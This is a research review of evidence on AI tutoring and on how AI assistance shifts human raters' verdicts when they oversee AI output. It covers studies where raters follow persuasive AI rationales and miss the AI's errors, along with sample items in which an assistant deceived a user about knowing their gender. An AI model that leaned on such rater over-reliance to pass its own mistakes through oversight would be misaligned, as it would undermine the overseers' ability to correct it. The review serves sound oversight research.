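Diagnosing one mistake is easier than following a person's learning over weeks. *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict if students would answer their next question correctly, given their earlier answers. Small models designed for knowledge tracing were right 72 to 73% of the time. General language models that followed the instructions were right 59 to 67% of the time without extra training. Always predicting a correct answer would have been right 66.5% of the time. The language models were small or old and had to answer with a single word, so the result is weak evidence of what the best models of late 2026 could do.

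*Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap with one small language model, even after training it on student data. The model sometimes moved its estimate of a student's mastery in the wrong direction. A sensible design would have the language model interpret explanations and a separate tracing model keep the running estimates. People could also inspect those estimates more easily than a learner model that is only whatever the AI uses from an earlier conversation.

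Even an accurate learner model is useful only if it changes the teaching. *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?* (Borchers and Shou, 2025) took 75 scenarios from an older tutoring system and removed pieces of information, such as the student's mistakes, to see whether language models' replies changed. The replies changed little. Llama 3 70B adapted somewhat to student errors, while GPT-4o tended to give overly direct feedback.

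A newer model did much better at understanding the learner. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro descriptions of 2,000 invented learners and asked it to plan a series of activities for each. When they tested it on 200 of the descriptions, it correctly identified whether the learner was a novice, well informed or misinformed 98.5% of the time. Yet its choice of how much support to give scored only slightly better than a random choice. The scores came from fixed rules based on theories of learning, and they did not track the ratings of 31 trained educators, who gave even the lowest-scoring plans an average of 4.46 out of 5. So the model may have adapted better than its score suggests, or the educators may have been too generous. (Training a tutor to raise such a score brings problems of its own.)

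*MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) tested the use of a diagnosis more directly by giving small tutor models either the right diagnosis or a deliberately wrong one. After tutoring, simulated students solved a new problem 76.6% of the time when the tutor had the right diagnosis and 80.8% when it had the wrong one, a difference that could easily be chance. The tutors may have ignored the diagnosis, or the simulated students may have recovered after any reasonable lesson, which real people might not do.

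### When to help and when to push

The most detailed test of how tutors adapt is TutorMoments, a benchmark from *When Help is Unhelpful* by Zhang, Ross and colleagues. Experienced mathematics teachers read transcripts of real one-to-one tutoring and marked moments when the tutor should have made the work more accessible or asked more of the student. The researchers took 260 moments of each kind. At each one, an AI tutor took over for three turns with a simulated student. Another model judged whether the tutor had given the kind of help needed without doing too much of the thinking for the student.

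The tutors first received a plain prompt to use everything they knew about great tutoring. A second, explicit prompt described the trade-off between support and challenge. The table shows how often the human tutors and three of the seven AI models responded appropriately.

| Tutor | Support, plain prompt | Challenge, plain prompt | Support, explicit prompt | Challenge, explicit prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
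| Human tutors (no prompt) | 45.8% | 18.2% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.5% | 20.8% | 85.8% | 83.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.7% | 22.3% | 89.6% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 26.9% | 4.6% | 77.3% | 53.1% |

By default, the models helped too much and rarely challenged anyone. The human tutors did no better, but the teachers had looked for moments that tutors mishandled, so those figures understate how well people usually teach. An overseer's tutor with the same habits would explain the flaw in the Curie answer when it should ask the rater to find it. The tutor would also have little evidence for its learner model, because the rater's own explanation reveals the most about their skill.

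One paragraph of instructions made a large difference, though part of the gain may come from telling the models what the scoring rewards. It is also unclear whether the models chose their moments better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 became much more selective, but the instructions hardly changed how much Claude Opus 4.8 varied its mix of moves between the two kinds of moment, so Opus may have just challenged students more in both. When Zhang and colleagues compared the scoring with teachers' judgments of human tutors, it detected only 55% of the challenges that the teachers had seen. No real students took part, so the benchmark cannot show whether better-timed help leads to more learning.

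### Why help can hinder an expert

The right amount of help also depends on what the learner already knows. Detailed guidance helps novices but can be useless or harmful to experts, which psychologists call the expertise reversal effect. *Rethinking pre-training* attributes it to limits on how much people can process at once. Step-by-step instructions save effort for novices, who have no framework for the material, but experts have to spend effort reading the instructions and fitting them to what they already know.

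A new rater checking a claim about a prize might benefit from a worked example that checks the person, the prize and the date in turn. A historian of science might already know that 1911 was the year of the chemistry prize, and the example would then get in the way. But the same historian may need a worked example if the next item is code. A tutor should therefore set its level of support separately for each skill, rather than by the rater's job title.

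A fair amount of evidence supports the effect. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* describes a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues that covered 60 studies and almost 6,000 people. It also appears in professional training. *Twelve Tips for Recognizing and Addressing the Adverse Effects of Medical Education* cites a study in which adding text to an animation helped novices, while experts did better without it. But the effect isn't universal. *The Effects of Question Prompts and Worked Examples* notes research in which worked examples of mathematical argument were most useful to students who already knew more. Prior knowledge is a good first guide to how much help to give, and the tutor can then check by removing some help and seeing what the person can do.

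### A learner model for an overseer

Learner models in schools record knowledge, skills, misconceptions, progress and sometimes emotional state. A learner model for an overseer would need most of these, along with a record of the mistakes the person makes when judging AI.

| What to track | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the subject | Questions about the facts behind an item |
| Each checking skill, such as matching dates to events or tracing a citation | Locating flaws in new items without hints |
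| Misconceptions, including beliefs about AI such as "specific details are usually right" | The person's reasons for a verdict |
| Errors the person tends to miss, by type | Known-answer items with one planted flaw |
| Good work the person tends to reject | Known-answer items with no flaw |
| Confidence compared with accuracy | A stated probability with each verdict |
| Need for support | Results with and without hints on similar items |
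| Forgetting and fatigue | Results after a break and late in a session |

In the tutor's record of a learner, the errors the person tends to miss are the most useful entry for choosing practice, and also the easiest to misuse. The tutor should also record the good work the person wrongly rejects, so that it doesn't mistake someone who is suspicious of everything for a skilled evaluator.

Filling in this table would take many practice items. If a rater misses three out of ten planted date errors, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 11 to 60%. A tutor that covers a dozen kinds of error would need well over a hundred known-answer items to estimate one rater's miss rates even that roughly. It could start with averages from other raters and concentrate on the kinds of error that would do the most harm if missed.

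## Do students tutored by AI do better once the tutor is gone?

Students tutored by AI sometimes do better once the tutor is gone, but many trials find no difference and some find that students do worse. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford review, searched 1,686 papers for studies that could separate the effects of AI from other causes. It found 52, of which 42 examined AI that students use themselves. AI seemed more likely to help when students used it to understand new material than when it did their work for them, but neither use helped consistently. Students often enjoyed learning with AI even when it didn't help them learn more.

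These studies mostly tested subjects such as mathematics, programming and economics rather than judging AI output. But the best of them measured how well students did on new problems after the AI was gone, which is what a tutor for overseers would have to improve. Researchers often report the results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores vary. A gain of 0.1 SD would move a student from the middle of a typical class to about the 54th percentile, and a gain of 0.3 SD to about the 62nd.

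### Two chatbots in Turkey

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey to three groups for four 90-minute mathematics sessions. One group practised with GPT Base, GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window. Another used GPT Tutor, the same model with guidance from teachers and instructions to give hints instead of answers. The control group used textbooks. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

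During practice, students using GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control group, and those using GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than the control group, apparently because they had relied on it for answers, while those who had used GPT Tutor scored about the same as the control group. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) puts the exam results at 0.19 SD below the control group for GPT Base and 0.01 SD below for GPT Tutor.

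A training manager who saw only the practice grades would have rated both chatbots far above the textbook. GPT Tutor avoided the harm, but despite much better practice grades, its students did no better on the exam than those who used the textbook. An overseer's tutor that only matched a textbook would hardly be worth building. It is also unclear what made GPT Tutor safer, because unlike GPT Base, it both held back answers and had information from teachers.

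### Where students learned more

Before language models existed, tutoring software already taught about as well as human tutors, according to two reviews cited in *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), one of which is Ma and colleagues' 2014 meta-analysis. That software relied on hints that people wrote in advance for each exercise. A language model can discuss almost any subject, so a tutor built on one could cover far more of what overseers check.

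Northcutt and colleagues at the company Handshake AI tested tutors of this kind with 2,383 participants preparing for the GRE, a graduate school admissions exam. Each student spent an hour with one of 13 AI models, with a human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated educational videos, then answered new questions without help. Students with AI tutors improved by 6.15 percentage points more than those who watched videos (95% confidence interval 4.08 to 8.21), which is up to two more correct answers out of 27. Human tutors did better than the AI by 0.58 points. This difference met the study's standard for equivalence overall, but not for the verbal questions alone.

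This is good evidence that 2026 models can teach something in an hour with very little special design. But the control group did no GRE practice during that hour, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the tutor from the effect of spending an hour solving GRE problems. The comparison with human tutors is also less certain than the number of students implies, because the equivalence test had only 1.59 degrees of freedom after adjusting for students who shared a tutor. This suggests that a few human tutors taught many of the sessions.

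Kestin and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, compared an AI tutor with a tougher alternative, a well-run interactive class. The 194 undergraduates in a Harvard physics course took one lesson each way, in random order. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), whose own trial of a school tutor was less encouraging, report in *One Click Away* that students learned roughly twice as much with the Harvard tutor. Students were tested immediately after each lesson, so the results give little evidence of what they remembered later. Kestin and colleagues also designed the tutor around those particular lessons, and a tutor for overseers would need the same work for each kind of output they check.

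The LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025), in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, compared AI tutoring with human tutoring over seven weeks in five UK secondary schools. The 165 students practised mathematics on a platform that opened a text chat when an answer revealed a misconception. Human tutors wrote the messages in some chats, while in others LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, drafted each message and a human tutor checked it before sending. The tutors approved 76.4% of the drafts with almost no changes. Students did at least as well with LearnLM on every measure, and better when they moved on to new topics. The result on new topics is encouraging evidence of transfer, though the students were learning from an AI and an expert supervisor together. An AI tutor for overseers might have no one to check its messages this way.

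Contractor and Reyes asked 211 US undergraduates to learn about an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay on it, either with ordinary generative AI (not a special tutor) or without AI. On a knowledge test without AI immediately afterwards, those who had used it scored 0.27 SD higher, and most of that gain remained a week later. The essays they wrote without AI a week later were also better in style and relevance, though not in overall quality. Open access to AI therefore helped these students, although it harmed the ones in Turkey. This may be because the undergraduates were using it to make sense of a new subject, while the Turkish students were practising methods and could have the chatbot do the practice for them.

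The largest gain came from practice with feedback. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes an experiment by Kumar and colleagues (2026) in which 968 adults practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided their attempts. They improved by 0.98 SD on most of the qualities measured, enough to move an average person to about the 84th percentile. The size of the gain may partly reflect a close match between what the AI coached and what the researchers scored. Even so, the arrangement resembles what an overseer would need, because people made their own attempts and the AI responded to them.

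### Where people learned less

Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 64 professional software engineers who were learning a new Python library. Those with an AI assistant scored 17% lower on a later quiz than those without one and, as Fan notes, did not finish significantly faster. Among other things, they were worse at reading and debugging code, which is much of what an engineer does when reviewing an AI's changes. Like these engineers, overseers will often be experienced people learning something new, rather than students who have yet to learn how to study.

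Grace Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 1,222 adults across three experiments on mathematics and reading. People gave better answers while they had AI help. Once it was taken away, they did about 0.42 SD worse than people who had never had it, and they gave up sooner. If the same happens to raters, losing persistence could matter as much as losing knowledge. For example, a rater who stops checking a sentence about Marie Curie before finding the wrong date will probably approve the sentence.

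In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) used logic puzzles to study the process more closely. The 124 participants, all adults with degrees, used five clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone at first, then for 20 minutes under one of three conditions, then alone again. One group had no AI. The other two could click for help, losing a few points per click in one group and more in the other. Each click revealed the correct place of one object without explaining why it belonged there.

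Everyone saw the full solution after each puzzle, and every group improved. The number of objects placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 without AI, by 1.66 with expensive help and by 1.32 with cheap help. The difference between no AI and cheap help could easily be chance, since it passed only a lenient statistical test. In the final puzzles all three groups were equally accurate, but people who had received cheap help took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had worked without AI. This is weak evidence of harm, and the help was very unlike tutoring. The study shows more clearly that people's work with AI can be a misleading guide to how well they will do without it. When Wu and colleagues used performance in the middle phase to predict final performance, they overestimated people who had used the AI and underestimated those who had not.

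Differences in study time complicate some of the negative results. Barcaui (2025) had Brazilian undergraduates prepare a presentation with ChatGPT or with traditional materials, then gave them a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT users scored 11 percentage points lower. But Walker and colleagues report that they had spent only 3.2 hours preparing, compared with 5.8 for the others, so they may have learned as much per hour and scored lower because they studied for less time.

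The same thing seems to happen outside experiments. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian et al., 2026) analysed 3.2 million interactions on a mathematics platform. After ChatGPT's release, older students spent less time on problems that they could easily paste into a chatbot than on problems with graphs, which were harder to paste. On later supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer on the easily pasted problems fell by about 25% relative to the graph problems. The students weren't randomly assigned to use AI, and the researchers couldn't see who used it. But the pattern appeared in the kind of problem that chatbots could most easily solve for people, and it is hard to think of another change at that time that would have produced it.

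### Giving whole schools and courses a tutor

In most of these trials, students had a tutor for no more than a few hours, and researchers made sure they used it. Two large trials in 2026 show what can happen when an institution simply provides a tutor.

Oreopoulos and Low ran their experiment in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. In each school they randomly chose one or two of the three grades, and students in those grades who were behind in mathematics used the practice website Khan Academy in their daily remedial sessions. Its AI tutor, Khanmigo, was one click away and gave guiding questions but not answers. Students in the other grades had their usual sessions, which mixed small-group teaching with other mathematics software. On the district's standard test, the Khan Academy students gained an extra 1.3 percentile ranks per term, or about 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year. Oreopoulos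 and Low estimate that a full year of active participation raised scores by 0.14 SD.

The AI tutor may not have caused the gains. The trial compared a whole programme with ordinary lessons, and the gains were about what one would expect from the same amount of Khan Academy practice without AI. They were also within the 0.05 to 0.20 SD range typical of mathematics practice software. The tutor may have added little because students made limited use of it. In the second year, 96% of students tried Khanmigo at least once, but the typical student wrote to it on only a third of practice days and in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the rest were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

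A companion experiment better isolated the tutor's effect, because all 6,997 students used the same practice platform and only some had the AI. The tutor slowed practice, so students answered fewer questions, and it did not significantly improve their overall learning on a later test. It did help with one practised item when students had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, a rule that may have given them a reason to read the explanations.

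The other field trial had the most discouraging result. Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, randomised access to an AI tutor among 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at a large US university. When they compared sections of the same course, they found that access lowered final grades by 0.37 SD, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile. Access also reduced activity in the course's online system by 0.90 SD. First-generation students appeared to lose the most.

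Course grades include coursework as well as exams, so they measure unaided skill less well than a supervised test does. With only 30 instructors, a few unusual classes could also have strongly affected the result. But the fall in activity suggests an explanation that short trials would miss. Students who have a tutor may do less of the other things that teach them, such as reading, exercises and discussion. Overseers also learn from colleagues and from arguing over hard cases. If a tutor replaced those, overseers would learn less overall unless it taught them at least as much.

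### Does it depend on who does the thinking?

The leading explanation for these mixed results is that people learn when they do the mental work themselves but not when the AI does it for them. This has a sound basis in psychology, since people acquire skills by recalling facts, trying methods and correcting mistakes, all of which take effort. Fan reviewed the evidence and noted that researchers can randomly assign the kind of help people get, such as answers or hints, but have so far only observed how much thinking people then do. The kind of help doesn't determine the amount of thinking, because someone can click through hints without reading them or study a complete answer carefully.

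Across four studies, how well people did was consistently related to how they chose to use AI. Among Shen and Tamkin's engineers, those who asked the AI for explanations still learned the library, while those who had it write or debug their code scored far lower. Contractor and Reyes found that students who used AI to explain concepts kept more of their gains than those who used it to draft text. In Grace Liu and colleagues' experiments, the later losses were concentrated among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. Wu and colleagues found that the share of time people spent thinking before they asked for help predicted their improvement at the puzzles, though only slightly, while the number of times they asked did not.

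None of this proves that the way people used AI caused the difference. A motivated engineer is more likely to ask for an explanation, and would probably have learned more anyway. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) shows how much this kind of selection could matter. Yao followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site and looked for signs of AI use in their practice, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Ordinary users with stronger signs of AI use improved slightly more slowly. Among users who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI, these signs had no clear link to slower improvement, and newer competitors who moved towards this style of practice tended to do better in the contests. Yao suggests that qualifying rounds screen out people who let AI replace their practice.

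Experiments that randomly assign the type of help avoid this problem. Fan counts three, led by Bastani, Kumar and Alsaiari. But Alsaiari and colleagues (2026) mainly measured whether their 329 students revised their work after feedback, not what they could do later without it. Students were more likely to revise after specific directions than after questions that prompted them to reflect, and most likely after a mixture of both.

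There are more such experiments than Fan's three. Walker and colleagues include trials by Fischer et al. (2025), Cao et al. (2026), Rotter et al. (2026) and Singh et al. (2026). Contractor and Reyes describe another at the Technical University of Munich. The table lists them alongside the Turkish trial.

| Trial | Students | Help that researchers compared | Later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Nearly 1,000 in high school | Open chatbot, hints or textbook | Open chatbot 17% below textbook; hints about equal to textbook |
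| Munich | 452 in introductory programming | Open ChatGPT, guided tutor or no AI | No gain from either AI |
| Fischer and colleagues | 334 at university | Tutor throughout, tutor after ten minutes alone, or textbook only | 0.34 SD above textbook with the tutor throughout; 0.13 SD, possibly chance, after a delay |
| Cao and colleagues | 199 at college | Immediate answer with explanation, or encouragement and hints first | Immediate answer better |
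| Rotter and colleagues | 105 at university | Access timed by an algorithm, open access or no AI | Timed access better than open access, but not clearly better than no AI |
| Singh and colleagues | 97 graduate students | Help on request, help after an attempt, or no AI | No significant difference |

The simple explanation, that an AI tutor should make people struggle before it tells them anything, is wrong, because the more restrictive version did not always produce better results. It did in Turkey and in Rotter and colleagues' trial, but in both cases it only brought students level with those who had no AI. In Fischer and colleagues' trial, students who had to read alone for ten minutes gained less than those who could ask questions from the start. Cao and colleagues' students reported more mental effort and more independence when they had to work through hints, but they scored lower on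 the test.

A better version is that people need to think about the idea they are supposed to learn, and that a well-explained answer sometimes prompts this better than a series of hints. The results fit what psychologists know about novices, who learn well from worked examples. Cao and colleagues were teaching a principle of multimedia design that may have been new to many of the students, so an explained answer gave them something to learn from. But this version is harder to test, because after any trial one can say that the successful tutor got people to think and the unsuccessful one did not. To test it more directly, researchers could give everyone the same tutor but require some of them to explain each answer in their own words, check that they did, and then test both groups without AI.

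The choice of exercises may also matter. Chung and colleagues (2026) gave 770 Taiwanese high-school students the same GPT-4o tutor for a five-month programming course. Half practised in a fixed order from easy to hard, and a system chose each exercise for the other half based on signs of how they were learning. The second group scored 0.15 SD higher on a certification exam taken without AI. This modest gain came entirely from choosing what students should practise next, which is the purpose of a learner model.

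### From students to overseers

A few studies have tested working adults instead of students. In a three-month experiment described by Yao, Autor and colleagues (2026) gave AI to practising patent lawyers. It improved their drafting while they had it. On a later task without AI, the senior lawyers did better than colleagues who had never been given it, but the junior lawyers showed no average gain. The juniors' scores were more often either good or poor, which suggests that AI sped up learning for some and replaced it for others. If overseers respond in the same way, an average could hide a group of new raters who are getting worse.

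Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) studied a call centre where workers who had been using an AI assistant still handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they got it. They seem to have learned from its suggestions, which weren't designed as lessons, although ordinary experience may explain part of the improvement. In surgery, the meta-analysis *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* combined four small studies with 268 participants. Trainees with AI tutors scored slightly higher on expert ratings of their technique than those with human instructors, but the certainty of that evidence was low.

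The finding most likely to carry over to raters is that good results with AI do not predict good results without it. It held for Turkish teenagers, professional engineers and adults doing puzzles, and there is no obvious reason why raters would differ. A trial of tutoring for overseers therefore needs a comparison group that gets the same practice without AI, as in Trattner's example. *StudentBench* did not have one.

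Employers might find it easier than schools to get people to use a tutor, because they can pay people for time spent learning and let them advance based on answers they give without help. But raters paid per item have an even stronger reason than students to rush through the lesson. Khanmigo was already part of a compulsory daily session, yet most students ignored it when they made mistakes.

More capable models may not change this much. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference between trials that used ChatGPT-3.5 and those that used ChatGPT-4, perhaps because the lessons rarely required the stronger model. A stronger model might matter more in lessons for overseers, since the material would often be at the limit of what any model can reliably judge.

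The comparison with students is weakest on the items that overseers find hardest, because the tutor may be wrong on them too, and a person who learns well from it will learn its mistakes. Schools teach mathematics with answer keys, and Wu and colleagues made sure their simulated AI was always right. School exams also protect against steering, since students who agree with the tutor earn marks only if it is right.

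Students usually have to produce an answer, while overseers have to check someone else's for flaws. The engineers' losses in code reading and debugging suggest that the two skills can suffer together, but this does not mean that tutoring improves both. A maths exam does not test whether someone would approve a false sentence about Marie Curie or reject a true one.

There is also little evidence about how long any benefit lasts. Contractor and Reyes waited a week before their final test. Barcaui waited 45 days, but those students had used a chatbot freely instead of a tutor. Walker and colleagues found no study that establishes whether gains from AI last longer than that. This matters because a rater might go on judging for months after the last lesson.

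## What does AI help do to raters' verdicts while it is on screen?

AI help makes raters' verdicts more like the AI's. This improves the verdicts when the AI is right, but in two of the four studies in this section it was linked to much worse verdicts when the AI was wrong. Most participants were paid raters judging AI output, so the results apply to overseers more directly than trials with students do, although the studies tested assistance rather than tutoring.

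In each study an AI also gave its own answer to every item, so researchers can see what people do when the AI helping them is wrong. For example, an AI is wrong if it accepts the false sentence "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911", whichever system wrote the sentence.

### Ten ways to show one fact-check

In the most detailed study, Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people whether individual sentences from Gemini's answers to real users were accurate. Three trained fact-checkers had settled the correct verdict on each of the 1,918 sentences by majority vote. The researchers also built an AI fact-checker from Gemini 1.5 Pro. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects word-for-word quotes as evidence, explains what they imply for each claim, and gives an overall verdict. The researchers ran it 50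 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of valid runs that agreed as its confidence.

In the first wave, 475 people rated the sentences without AI help and were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI. But the AI was much less reliable when it was unsure. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote among the raters was right 71.3% of the time. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI gave 89.3% accuracy overall, better than either alone. (The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same data, which probably flatters the result a little.)

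In the second wave, Jain and colleagues tested different kinds of help on these uncertain sentences by splitting raters into ten groups of about 72 people. One group had no help. Eight saw different parts of the AI's output, such as its search results, selected quotes, reasoning, verdicts or confidence. The tenth group saw two outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't.

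A display of evidence for the Curie sentence might include a quote listing her 1903 prize in physics and her 1911 prize in chemistry. A fuller display might show the same quotes, add that several sources confirm she won a Nobel Prize in 1911, and conclude that the sentence is accurate. Someone who has read that conclusion has less reason to check which prize she won in which year.

The table shows how often raters were right on the 280 sentences. The 45% figure is not in the published results but follows from the other numbers.

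| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Only the display of search results with selected evidence significantly raised average accuracy. It helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when the AI was wrong, perhaps because an AI can draw the wrong conclusion from sound quotes. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped even more when the AI was right, but lowered raters' accuracy by about 16 percentage points when it was wrong. Raters over-relied on the AI even though they saw an on-screen warning that the information could be misleading and the verdict incorrect.

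A verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance. When the AI was wrong, showing its verdict alone had no statistically significant effect on raters, but the result was close to significant, so it is only weak evidence that showing a verdict alone is safe. The two-sided display did not cause over-reliance, but it also did not help raters when the AI was right. Raters may have ignored it, since it had twice as much text as the next longest display and no one had trained the model to argue both sides.

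Carelessness is unlikely to fully explain over-reliance. Jain and colleagues offered a bonus equal to the hourly rate to raters who got at least 80% of their verdicts right. On the sentences the AI got wrong, the bonus raised the accuracy of raters without AI help from 61.4% to 67.1%, but it did not reduce over-reliance among raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts.

### Researching an answer one has already seen

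Evidence seems to be less useful to people who already know the AI's answer. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation of Lojban, an invented language. People first estimated which answer was correct. They then read an answer from GPT-4, researched it online, and gave a final estimate. Half also received questions from GPT-4 meant to help them check its argument.

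That guidance gave no overall advantage. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing their own research, even when the answers were wrong. The researchers connect this with confirmation bias.

People in both studies could consult evidence from the web, but two differences might explain why this result seems to conflict with the DeepMind result. The freelancers had read the AI's answer before they started looking, and their questions were harder for non-experts. Someone could find the right passage of contract law without understanding why it contradicted the answer. A better test would give everyone the same questions and evidence, and vary only whether they saw the AI's answer first.

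Recchia and colleagues also found that showing people arguments for both sides might help. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people discussed difficult questions with a model that was right 75% of the time on its own. Half only talked to the model and were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model. The other half also saw arguments for both answers and were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model. Recchia and colleagues report that these arguments improved accuracy when the model was wrong. The DeepMind raters who saw both sides showed no such gain, so the benefit may depend on the questions or on being able to talk to the model.

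### How many of the AI's errors do people catch?

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested assistance on a much wider range of oversight work. Its 416 raters made 35,613 judgments on 3,957 items in eight datasets. Some items were factual or cultural questions. For others, raters judged whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, or whether an AI agent had behaved suspiciously.

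Three people judged each item without help, and three judged it with each of two kinds of assistance. Each group's verdict was its most common answer. With the first kind of assistance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short rationale. With the second, Gemini 3 Flash broke the question into smaller ones and answered the ones it was confident about.

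Shi and colleagues measured how often people are right on the items the AI gets right (q₁) and on the items it gets wrong (q₀). People who always copied the AI would have a q₁ of 100% and a q₀ of 0%.

On items Sonnet got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with its list of answers. On items Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's smaller questions. On items the AI got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points with Sonnet's help and 11.5 points with Gemini's. The table converts these results into approximate numbers per 1,000 items.

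| Help | People right overall | People right where the AI was right | People right where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, compared with Sonnet | 625 | 498 of 653 | 127 of 347 |
| Sonnet's list of answers | 617 | 546 of 653 | 71 of 347 |
| None, compared with Gemini | 625 | 493 of 634 | 132 of 366 |
| Gemini's smaller questions | 645 | 566 of 634 | 80 of 366 |

With Gemini's help, people gave about 20 more correct verdicts per 1,000 items but corrected about 52 fewer of its errors.

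Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not show that the assistance caused the changes. They collected the three conditions in separate studies, and their records do not establish that they assigned people at random. Some groups were also small, with only 11 people judging the robot tasks without help. The researchers decided whether an item counted as an error using AI answers from separate runs, some with a web search that the assistants lacked, so raters did not always see the answer that was counted as the AI's.

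Still, lower ability among the assisted raters could not easily explain the pattern, because less able raters would probably have done worse on both kinds of item. With both kinds of help, the assisted raters did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong, as one would expect if they were following it. The raters in the DeepMind study who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did the same.

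Giving people alternatives did little to prevent this. In the deception dataset, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another answer on its list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time, even though they couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred. In one conversation, an assistant answered a question in a way that assumed its user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three unaided raters correctly called this deceptive. Sonnet's list included that answer, but it also included the rationale that the assistant had truthfully admitted not knowing the user's gender. Two of the three raters who saw the list chose "not deceptive". Shi and colleagues picked this example because assistance made such a large difference, so it shows how people can be misled more than how often they are.

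Gemini's smaller questions could lead people to its answer less obviously. When raters chose the better of two replies to a worried user, Gemini had already filled in which reply was more empathetic and which was better overall. All three raters who saw this chose the reply Gemini favoured, while three raters without help all chose the other. On the cultural questions, Gemini answered 96% of the smaller questions itself, so people mostly reviewed its work.

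The effects also varied by task. Both kinds of help raised accuracy on questions about bias and fairness by more than 30 points. On detailed plans for robot tasks, raters with help approved more of both the safe and the unsafe plans. Their accuracy therefore rose on safe plans but fell on unsafe ones, from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's.

### Why the average can hide the loss

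If an AI is right on a fraction p of items, people's overall accuracy is p × q₁ + (1 − p) × q₀, where q₁ is their accuracy on the items the AI gets right and q₀ is their accuracy on the items it gets wrong. When the AI is usually right, q₁ has more weight, so a small gain in q₁ can cancel a large loss in q₀.

As AI improves, people's overall accuracy becomes a worse measure of whether its help makes them miss its errors. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time, and its help reduces people's accuracy on the items it gets wrong from 60% to 20%. That lowers their overall accuracy by only 2 percentage points. If they also improve by just over 2 points on the other items, their overall accuracy stays the same, even though they now miss 80% of the AI's errors instead of 40%.

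That is a bad trade for oversight. A person who agrees with the AI when it is right adds little, because the AI's verdict alone would have given the same result. People add value mainly by correcting its mistakes. If they repeat those mistakes instead, their verdicts can become training data that rewards them. Adding more raters may not help, because they may all have read the same persuasive rationale. The average still matters, since rejecting good work also does harm, but it doesn't show whether people are catching the AI's mistakes.

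A less accurate judge can correct more of a model's errors than a more accurate one. In Shi and colleagues' study, unaided people were slightly less accurate overall than Sonnet or Gemini, yet they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets. Always choosing correctly between Sonnet's verdict and the people's would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. But the automatic methods that Shi and colleagues tried for making this choice did no better on average than relying on whichever of the two was more accurate.

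An AI's confidence may not identify the items that most need human review. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found that on deception-detection tasks, GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. On such tasks, a system that sends people only the items the AI is unsure about would miss many of the AI's errors. The second wave of the DeepMind study tested evidence on sentences where the AI had low confidence, so its encouraging result provides little information about errors the AI makes confidently.

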